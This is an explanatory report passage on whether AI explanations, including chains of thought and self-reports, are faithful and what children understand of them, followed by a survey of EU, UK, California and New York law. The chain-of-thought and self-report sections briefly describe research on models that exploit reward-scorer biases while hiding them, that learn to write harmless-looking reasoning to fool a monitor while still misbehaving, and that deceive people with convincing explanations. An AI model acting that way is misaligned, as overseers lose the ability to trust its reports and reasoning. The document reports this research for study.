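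### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues (2025) argue that people shouldn't treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's decision without further checks. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them this way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They consider a chain faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include all the relevant causes.

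The planted-hint experiments provide evidence against the last condition, but the others can fail too. In one example, a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the change. In another, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues attribute such failures to the way transformers compute. A network may recall a fact and calculate it at the same time, but a written chain can present only one of these routes.

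The deletion result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a written step could contribute to an answer that the model would have reached without it, as with the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short text about a huge computation has to leave things out. They planted hints in three small models and found that, in every setting, at least 80% of the chains failed the usual test. Among other tests of the failed chains, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so in those cases the chain had influenced the answer.

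They also sampled many chains for the same question. If *c* of *n* chains mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains does so is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

With the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 90% for one model at *k* = 16, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the chains were incomplete. But the probability rises with *k* whenever a few chains mention the hint. If 2 of 20 chains mention it, a random set of ten has a 76% chance of including at least one of them, while a pupil who reads a single chain has only a 10% chance of learning about the hint.

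Their last argument is that a chain can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for option C, and that argument might then lead it to choose C. The chain would be a real cause of the answer, but a reader would not know that the model would have argued for another option if the professor had preferred it. This argument refutes the claim that chains are irrelevant to the answer, but it gives much less support to the idea that readers can rely on them.

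Chains of thought should be more informative when a task needs written steps. A network has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it may have to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation to use them later. The experiment that removed word directions from Claude's activations fits this idea, since performance on mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working. OpenAI similarly suggests that the risk of Astra evading its monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

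However, a model can need the extra tokens without needing their content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such as dots, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. The extra tokens may simply give the network more opportunity to compute.

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a particular chain of thought by altering the chain. Suppose a model works out the perimeter of a triangle as 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. If researchers change the written 13 to 14 and let the model continue, an answer of 31 would show that it used the written number, while an answer of 30 would suggest that it reached the answer some other way. According to Young, in earlier tests of this sort on Claude models, the answer's dependence on the chain varied considerably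 between tasks.

### Reports on internal states

Some of a model's reports about itself have a basis. Young cites research showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track what information the model has. When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of him, but outside the chat format it completed an unfinished sentence about him with "Pickleball". But tracking whether it has an answer is simpler than describing how it computed one, and Claude failed to describe how it computed 36 + 59.

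Training can also stop a model from reporting an influence. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers. One such bias favoured poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. The training penalised any mention of the biases, so the model did not reveal them when asked. Yet a feature representing the biases was active on all 100 short chat prompts that the team tried, and on only one when they removed the chat format as a control. Suppressing this and related features in one example reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

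Attempts to train models to explain themselves faithfully have had limited success. Barez and colleagues describe one that penalised inconsistent explanations, but the models still often gave plausible, unfaithful reasons on complex problems. In another experiment, training rewarded models for chains of thought that looked acceptable to a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to misbehave. If a model's self-explanations sound better after training, that is therefore weak evidence that they are more accurate, unless researchers check them with a test that was not used in the training.

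A fair test of introspection would start from an internal state that researchers had created. For example, they could activate a model's features for California and ask it which US state it was representing. The answer "California" would prove little if the model had already written "Sacramento", because anyone reading the conversation could infer it. The test would need an internal state that could not be inferred from the text, and control runs in which the researchers changed nothing, to count false reports. The researchers should also ask a second model to guess the internal state from the same conversation. If it did as well as the first, there would be no reason to think that the first had introspected. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still classes the idea that models have privileged access to their internal states as a hypothesis.

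## What people, and children in particular, understand from an explanation

A pupil who reads that her failed essay would have passed with two spelling errors instead of four may learn something true about the program, or something false, or she may just feel that somebody has answered her. Researchers can find out which only by asking her to do something with the explanation. Four abilities matter most in practice:

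- Prediction: she can say what the program would do with a changed essay.
- Error detection: she notices when the program has gone wrong, for example by counting her surname as a spelling error.
- Contesting: she knows which fact or step to dispute.
- Reliance: she accepts the program's marks when they are right and doubts them when they are wrong.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The pupil can now predict that two fewer errors would have been enough. She can't conclude that spelling mattered more than linking words, because two more linking words would also have been enough. She will notice a miscount by the program only if she counts her errors herself.

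Feeling informed is different from understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that user studies typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how well they say they understand it, and that the results are often inconsistent. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on a university admissions algorithm, people who saw the algorithm's inner workings did better on questions about it but didn't feel that they understood it any better.

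### Why accuracy is not enough

Many experiments test whether explanations help people make more correct decisions. This is an unreliable test of understanding, because accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement.

Suppose a teacher decides, essay by essay, whether to accept a program's mark. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of the right marks and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 85% and 55%. The gap between the two percentages is 30 points in both cases, so she is no better at telling right marks from wrong ones. She has only become more willing to accept them. The effect on her accuracy depends on how good the program is:

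| Share of the program's marks that are right | Her correct decisions without explanations | Her correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 77% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 62% | 53% |

An experimenter who tested only the best of these programs would report a gain of nine points. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. To detect it, an experiment has to include enough wrong outputs and count them separately.

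### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. The participants were 200 adults in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw four types of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from health measurements. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any mistake came from the reader.

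For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false. The other sounded relevant but concerned something the explanation didn't cover, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct about what it contained | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | How important those two measurements are |
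| Ranking of measurements by overall importance | 68% | Whether raising a measurement raises or lowers the risk |
| Counterfactual | 53% | How important the changed measurements are |
| The model itself, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% | The combined effect of several measurements |

People did much worse at recognising when an explanation left out the information they needed. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three options. They did worse with the chart and the ranking, even though they understood these best and rated them as easier to understand. People who scored well on statements about what an explanation showed scored no better on statements about what it left out.

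The problem was made worse by confidence, since people who read something into the importance ranking that wasn't there were more confident than those who noticed the information was missing. They also made a consequential mistake by treating a measure of how much a variable matters as a guide to what would happen if the variable increased. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even an expert can't reliably infer that effect from SHAP values.

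The study has some weaknesses. Each participant judged only one statement of each kind per explanation, and the statements differed between explanations, so some may have been harder. People may also avoid "cannot infer" because it feels like giving up. But a pupil who gets a neat bar chart with her mark is also tempted to draw a conclusion from it, and she won't be given "cannot infer" as an option.

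### Explanations that people find hard

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), the explanation that people found hardest may have been the most useful. In the experiment, 288 adults accepted or rejected loan applications. One group had no help from AI. A second saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this plus an explanation: three similar applications, SHAP values, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals. Everybody practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without feedback. The model was wrong about three of those eight, although participants had read that it was 83% accurate.

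Participants rated the counterfactual explanations as harder to understand than the SHAP values on a five-point scale, though the experiment didn't test what they had understood. Cau and Spano had predicted that SHAP values would help accuracy most, but they found no significant advantage. Counterfactuals did slightly better, and that result also missed the significance threshold (*p* = 0.0149, against a threshold of 0.01 set in advance because the researchers were testing several hypotheses).

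In a further analysis that separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, counterfactuals were associated with more accurate decisions (*p* = 0.0015), but the benefit was smaller when the model was right. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals sometimes confuse people who would otherwise have followed a correct prediction. The benefit may also have come mainly from people rejecting wrong predictions, which would be a sign of good reliance. Because Cau and Spano did this analysis after seeing the main results, and the baseline was people with no AI, the finding needs another experiment to test it before others build on it.

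The model's stated confidence had a clearer effect. When it was high, the odds that a participant agreed with the prediction were about 3.4 times as great. Yet only two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. (Participants' own decisions were still more accurate on the high-confidence cases, perhaps because those applications were easier to judge.)

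### Explanations and over-reliance

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues found that people who had AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help, but no better than people who had only the predictions. Later pooled results also showed almost no extra gain from explanations, and studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites that meta-analysis and reports a similar result for explanations written by language models. The explanations had little or no effect on average accuracy, but people relied on the predictions more and took longer to decide. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more, as with the teacher in the table.

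The effect of an explanation can depend on the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had people make a choice, see the AI's suggestion, and choose again. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, people without AI experience who saw a text explanation switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. But bar charts misled experienced people more often than text did, at 59.0%, so neither format was safer for everyone.

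One reason may be that an explanation makes a system look competent even if the explanation is poor. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people AI help with classifying prices. Explanations of individual predictions had some direct benefit, but they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and shifted responsibility towards it, which encouraged over-reliance. A deceptive system can exploit this effect. In an experiment with news headlines and trivia, some people saw only a verdict of true or false, while others saw a verdict followed by "because" and a reason. The result is the paper's title, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

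Some evidence suggests that explanations do help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts and found that all three types of explanation improved people's decisions. It measured accuracy, though, which can also rise because people accept more of a good model's advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay readers of radiology reports were more likely to reach the experts' answer, by majority vote, when they had an explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that explanations can help with tutoring decisions, especially for novices, but warns about over-reliance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research with clinicians, found that explanations often, but not always, raised trust in good systems and lowered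 it in error-prone ones.

These results may differ because readers can check some explanations, but not others, against something they can see or already know. For example, someone judging a text can look at the text, while someone judging a loan application can't find out whether the applicant will repay. This guess fits some of the experiments, but none of them set out to test it.

### How children think AI reasons

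Children already have some idea of how AI works before they are given an explanation. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) studied these ideas in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, using puzzles in which a solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

The researchers began with eight children aged 7 to 14, who solved the puzzles and then designed others they thought would be easy for them but hard for AI. A nine-year-old girl wrote a multiple-choice question about how to start a relationship, because "AI doesn't know about relationships." A seven-year-old boy asked for a circle made of squares, expecting AI to make only a perfectly round one. From the children's comments, the researchers identified three mental models of how AI reasons.

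They then looked for the same models in a larger group of 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) who visited their stall at a university science event in the United States. After solving at least two puzzles, each child wrote down whether AI could solve them and how. Two researchers sorted the answers independently and settled their disagreements.

| Mental model | What the child believes | Children | Example |
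|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | AI can reason because it is AI | 34 | "Because they are robots" |
| Deductive | AI applies rules or knowledge that it has been given | 34 | "Because AI is programmed with knowledge" |
| Inductive | AI finds patterns in data | 38 | "AI observes and trains patterns" |

The inherent model became less common with age, and no child above grade 6 expressed it. The inductive model became more common and was the most frequent by grade 7. The relationship between grade and model was statistically significant and moderate in size (χ²(10) = 32.00, Cramér's V = 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1).

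The direction of this trend is believable, but the details are uncertain. There were only 2 children from grade 3, 13 from grade 7 and 8 from grade 8. Half of the 18 combinations of grade and model had an expected count below five, and the chi-square test is unreliable with counts that small. The children were also visitors to a science event in one city, and most wrote only a sentence. A ten-year-old who writes "because they are robots" may know more but not want to spend time writing it down.

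The three models could plausibly lead children to understand the same explanation differently. For example, children might be told that an essay would have passed with two fewer spelling errors. A child with the inherent model may see no reason to question a mark from something so clever. A child with the deductive model may assume that a programmer chose how many marks to deduct for each error, and ask who. In a trained network, nobody chose this, which makes sense only to a child who has some idea of learning from examples. Dangol and colleagues therefore suggest teaching the general pattern first, for instance that a language model predicts words from patterns in large amounts of text, and explaining individual decisions afterwards, though they didn't test this.

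The researchers expected that children who used chatbots would think differently, because some chatbots show their reasoning step by step. They found no significant relationship between chatbot use and how the children thought (*p* = 0.076), nor one for any other type of AI. They didn't ask whether the children had read any of that reasoning, so the survey doesn't show whether reading it helps.

Younger children's trust may also rest more on how a device behaves than on how it works. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, used questionnaires and interviews with children aged 6 to 11 in Scotland who were growing up with smart speakers. Most overestimated the speakers' intelligence, were unsure whether the speakers had feelings or could act on their own, and believed it was wrong to be rude to them. Earlier work they review found that children judge such devices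 to be smart because the devices know many facts and answer quickly. In the co-design session with the puzzles, a nine-year-old likewise argued that AI "knows everything" and pointed to its speed.

### What children ask, and what they notice

Researchers could design better explanations for children if they knew what children want explained. In June 2021, Lemaignan, Newbutt and colleagues put a social robot in the corridor of an English school for children with special educational needs (*UNICEF Guidance on AI for Children*, 2021). The project focused on autistic children. Over three weeks, about 50 pupils aged 13 to 16 could walk up to the robot and press buttons to choose what it did, such as telling a story or playing calm music. A researcher stood nearby, wrote down every question the pupils asked about the robot, and answered as well as possible.

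The pupils asked more than 60 questions in 13 days of use, or four to five a day. The team was still analysing the questions and didn't report what they were, so designers can't use the paper to decide which explanations to write. But these pupils did have questions when there was somebody they could ask, in their own words and at a moment they chose. In the adult experiments, by contrast, everyone gets the same explanation and can't ask a follow-up.

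There is more evidence about whether children notice bad explanations. In the game AI Puzzlers, children solve visual puzzles and see how AI models handle the same ones. Researchers tried it with over 100 children in grades 3 to 8 and worked more closely with 21 children aged 6 to 11. The University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) reports that the children spotted errors in both the AI's solutions and its written explanations. Some began asking the AI to explain its reasoning. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025) reports that they found the explanation often didn't match the solution.

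So children of primary-school age can catch an unfaithful or mistaken self-explanation, at least when they can see the right answer. A coloured grid lets them see at once that the AI is wrong, but with a history answer or an essay mark they would have only the explanation to go on. The sessions also had no comparison group that played without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped the children find errors or just gave them something else to find errors in.

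Knowing how a chatbot was built doesn't guarantee sensible trust in it either. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils made their own chatbots and rated how far they trusted them. Middle-school pupils trusted theirs more than the quality of the design justified. High-school pupils' trust was more conditional and closer to the quality of what they had made. Some children seemed to judge a chatbot by whether it served its purpose rather than whether its answers were correct. But the two groups had different settings, schedules and lessons, so age may not be the cause of the difference in trust.

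### Age, errors and the missing experiments

To answer the question directly, researchers could give some children an AI's answers with explanations and others the answers alone, include some wrong answers, and compare how many of those each age group caught. Published experiments like this are hard to find. Most of the controlled research on children's trust varies who gives the information and whether it is accurate.

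Li and Yow had 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore watch either a robot or a human adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. They then checked whether the children accepted the same informant's names for new objects. Children of all these ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. When the informant had made mistakes, the younger children were more willing to accept new information from the human than from the robot, as Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* describes.

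Other experiments give different patterns. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes one in which younger children leaned towards the robot and older ones increasingly towards the human. *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* reports that, in a study by Baumann and colleagues, three-year-olds trusted both equally and five-year-olds preferred the robot. The tasks differed, and the children were mostly preschoolers learning from a robot they could see, so these results don't justify concluding that trust in a chatbot rises or falls steadily through the school years.

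Newer studies use settings closer to chatbots but still don't isolate the effect of an explanation. A University of Michigan project, *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), planned to show 216 children aged 7 to 14 a human's or a chatbot's answers to health questions. Some answers would be made up or contain faulty logic or typing mistakes, which could show which errors children recognise at which age. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026), 12 children aged 8 to 10 each worked with one of three AI agents that gave partly correct suggestions, then explained in interviews why they had believed or corrected them. With four children per agent, the interviews are likely to be more informative than any comparison between the agents.

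Studies of adults can't be used to predict how explanations will affect children, because their results point in opposite directions. A fluent written explanation could badly mislead children if they respond like adults without AI experience, but they could gain the most if they respond like the novices in tutoring decisions. Children also differ from both groups in reading ability, in what they believe AI is, and in how used they are to accepting answers from adults and textbooks. A twenty-minute experiment can't show how a child would respond to weekly explanations from the same program over a year. The child might learn to check them or to stop reading them.

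The participants also had a different role from a pupil whose essay has failed. In the loan study, as in most of the adult research, people used AI advice to make a decision about somebody or something else, while the pupil is the person the decision is about. She needs to know whether she has grounds to object and how to put them to a teacher. Contesting a result is the one ability of the four that these experiments hardly test.

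## What the law requires of AI used by children

A pupil who wants to contest a failing mark that an AI program helped decide needs to know why she failed. Her legal right to an explanation depends on where she lives, how much of the decision the program made, and how much the mark affects her future.

Laws on AI impose three sorts of duty. A disclosure duty requires a company or school to tell people that an AI system is in use, what it is for or how it works in general. For example, a school could tell every pupil, "A computer program marks these essays by counting linking words and spelling errors." An explanation duty requires reasons for a particular decision, so the answer has to be specific to each pupil. A record duty requires documents, logs or audit reports for a regulator or an auditor, and the pupil may never see them.

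### The EU judgment on automated decisions

The clearest duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Its Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this means the reasons for an individual decision or only a general description of the system. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, still read it mainly as a right to information about the process. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, took a broader view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

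In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to this information, her credit was very good. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that the information didn't match the profiling behind the refusal.

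The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result (paragraph 58). The word "actually" makes this the closest these laws come to requiring faithfulness, because a convincing account of some other procedure isn't enough. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real profiling result differed from the one she was told, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the real one (paragraph 65). Similarly, a school could not justify a program's mark by citing "too many careless slips" if the program had failed the essay for a different reason.

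The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to hand over its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation (59). If a school sent the pupil the three equations of the nine-number essay marker, or a list of every multiplication it had performed, the information would be accurate, but on the Court's reasoning it probably wouldn't satisfy the duty if she couldn't follow it.

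The person must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision, however complicated the operations were (61). According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which goes slightly further, she must be able to understand how the company used the data. The press release isn't binding, but this reading fits the reference to "procedure and principles" in the judgment itself. A company therefore can't avoid explaining a decision by saying that its network has billions of weights. This leaves open whether current methods allow it to comply.

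The Court suggested that, for profiling like the credit agency's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (62). "You would have passed with two spelling errors instead of four" is an example of such a counterfactual explanation. The Court said only that a national court could accept one, so companies can't assume it will always be enough.

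This suggestion is in some tension with the requirement to explain the procedure actually applied. The same counterfactual can be true of two programs that work differently, such as the rule program and the table program, so it doesn't tell a pupil which procedure produced her mark. According to the judgment, the right's main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it (55), which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it (56). A counterfactual could serve that purpose if it pointed to a miscounted error, but not if it left out the fact that the program penalised her dialect.

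The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making such a claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see (74, 76). The same procedure covers other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores that the expert had wanted. The Court also held that EU law precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret (75). An authority could therefore inspect material that the pupil would never see, but a claim of secrecy alone wouldn't justify withholding everything from her.

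### Which decisions the right covers, and what the GDPR says of children

This right applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A program's decision about who gets a place at a selective school would probably meet both conditions if no human were involved. An automated mark on a weekly practice quiz probably wouldn't meet the second, because little depends on the result. If a teacher reads an essay, considers the program's suggestion and decides on the mark herself, the decision isn't solely automated.

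But a decision can still fall under the rule even if a human signs it. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, if teachers almost always accepted the program's suggestions, a pupil could argue that the program had effectively decided her mark. The school would presumably reply that its teachers were free to disagree. But experiments find over-reliance in adults, so a teacher who can overrule a program may rarely do so.

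A chatbot's advice is harder to fit into the rule. If a chatbot tells a child that a friendship isn't worth saving, the advice isn't a decision about her in the ordinary legal sense, even if it affects her more than a quiz mark would.

The GDPR gives children the same right to an explanation as adults, and Article 12(1) requires information to be in clear and plain language, "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child". Recital 58 adds that the child should be able to understand the language easily. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

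Recital 71 goes further and says that significant, solely automated decisions should not concern a child. But Article 22, which regulates these decisions, doesn't distinguish between children and adults. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in their 2018 guidelines that the recital isn't an absolute prohibition, though they recommended that companies should not, as a rule, rely on the usual exceptions to justify making such decisions about children. They accepted that it might sometimes be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. Because such decisions remain possible, children may still need a right to have them explained.

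### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use. Its high-risk uses in education include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A program that marks school essays would normally count as evaluating learning outcomes. A chatbot that explains fractions on request probably wouldn't, unless it also assessed the pupil and used the result to steer what she learned next.

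Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The developer initially decides whether its system qualifies. Under this year's amendments, the developer must still document that assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it (Council of the European Union, 2026).

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for a deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the school. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limits and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Developers owe these duties to the school, not to the pupil. Article 26(11) separately requires the school to tell pupils when it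 uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Article 50 covers a wider range of systems, including ordinary chatbots. Developers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. It may be less obvious to a child, and another recital says that developers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of their age when a system is also meant for them. This duty doesn't require developers to explain where a chatbot's answers come from.

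Under Article 86 of the Act, a person can demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about her on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a human makes with a program's help, so it could apply to a teacher who sets a final mark after seeing the program's suggestion. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right in some other form.

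It is less clear how much the teacher would have to explain. A teacher who says "The program suggested a fail, and I agreed because the argument was hard to follow" has described the program's role and the main reason for the mark, but not why the program suggested a fail. If the suggestion decided the mark, the program's reasons seem to be a main element of the decision, though the Article doesn't state this explicitly. The school can also pass on only what it knows, which depends partly on what the developer provided under Article 13.

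These duties begin on different dates, because the EU amended the timetable in July 2026 with a law known as the AI Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates:

- 2 August 2026: the Act became generally applicable, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- 2 December 2026: existing systems that generate text, images or other content must start marking it as artificial.
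- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk systems in education and the other listed uses begin, 16 months later than planned.

The third date covers Article 13 and the school's duty to inform pupils. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus apparently didn't postpone, so the right to an explanation has formally existed since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems don't apply until December 2027. A school that received a request before then could argue that the right has no effect yet. It is safer for a pupil to assume that she can't rely on Article 86 until the end of 2027. She can already use the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

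The Omnibus also weakened a duty that affects how well teachers could explain AI. Schools and companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI understood it well enough. They now have to help staff develop that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

Finally, developers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, and the systems will have to log events automatically. Schools will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a pupil complained to a regulator, these records could show which version of the program had marked her essay and what it produced, though a log of the output wouldn't explain why the program produced it.

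### Recommended videos and the UK code

Children encounter AI more often in video feeds than in exam marking. In the EU, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers recommender systems, the programs that choose and rank what users see on online platforms. A platform must set out in its terms and conditions the criteria that matter most to its recommendations, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing those criteria. For example, a platform might say that it gives most weight to how long people watch similar videos.

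A platform can meet the Article's requirement to explain why it suggests certain information by disclosing one general text for all users. So a 14-year-old can't demand to know why a particular video about extreme dieting appeared in her feed. She has more control on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system.

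The Act's rules specifically for minors focus more on protecting them than on explaining decisions to them. Platforms that minors can use must ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, and must not show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Services aimed mainly at minors, or used mainly by them, must also explain their terms in language that minors can understand. To inform regulators, the largest platforms must assess the risks of their systems, including risks to children, and pay for independent audits every year. Regulators can also require these platforms to explain how their recommender systems work.

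The Digital Services Act contains one strong explanation duty, in Article 17. If a platform removes a user's video, makes it less visible or suspends her account because it considers her content illegal or against its rules, it must give her a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on and, where relevant, its use of automated tools. This duty entitles a teenager to reasons when a platform hides her video, but not when it recommends a video to her.

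The UK's Children's Code, officially the Age Appropriate Design Code, sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. Services have had to conform to it since September 2021. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, wrote it under the Data Protection Act 2018. The Code isn't a separate law, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account where it is relevant.

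Under the Code's transparency standard, services should give children short, prominent information in language suited to their age, with extra "bite-sized" explanations when they start to use a child's data. The Code suggests different formats for different ages, such as audio or video for children who can't yet read well. Under the profiling standard, services should switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. They should allow it only if they have measures to protect children from harmful effects, particularly content that damages their health or wellbeing. A child who turns on personalised recommendations should therefore be told what the service will do with her data, in words she can follow. The Code does not require the service to justify each recommendation afterwards. It doesn't cover schools themselves, although it can cover companies that sell learning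 apps.

### California

California passed the first of its two laws on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in October 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. According to Mondaq, this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. When an operator knows that a user is under 18, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

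The second law, SB 1119, received the governor's approval on 10 September 2026. It replaces the rules for known minors with much more detailed ones. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the main protections for children. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must do the following, among other things:

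- tell them periodically, in suitable language and format, that they are dealing with AI;
- turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, with some exceptions for children aged 16 and over;
- limit a session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, unless a parent changes these limits;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, flattering the child excessively or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support.

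SB 1119 seems to leave a gap between the old rules for known minors and the new duties towards children. It sets no later date for deleting the old rules, so the deletion takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027, while the new duties start six months later. On a plain reading, neither law will require a California operator to remind children to take breaks during the first half of 2027. The general duties to correct the impression that a chatbot is human and to have a suicide protocol stay in force throughout.

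SB 1119 requires an operator to present its safety disclosures in a way "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". By January 2028, and every two years after that, the operator must also test its interface with representative samples of children and parents to make sure they can find and use the safety features. Few laws require such evidence from the intended readers. But the tests concern settings and controls, so an operator could pass them even if no child understood why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

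The law's record-keeping requirements are stricter. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, describe how it tested for each kind of harm, and document what it did to reduce the risks it found. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. The first independent audits of chatbots already on the market are due by January 2029, with new ones every two years. Auditors must have access to all the documents they reasonably need. The Attorney General receives a summary and can obtain the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million don't need an audit until 2032.

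A child can sue an operator for actual harm caused by a breach of the main protections, including the notices and the limits on what the chatbot may say. The statute does not give her a right to an explanation of the answer that harmed her. If the operator knows that the answer led to serious self-harm, it must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. These would be valuable evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they would not show why it wrote it.

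### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's new law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state already required operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. The new law adds a ban on certain features for minors, according to the Indian Express.

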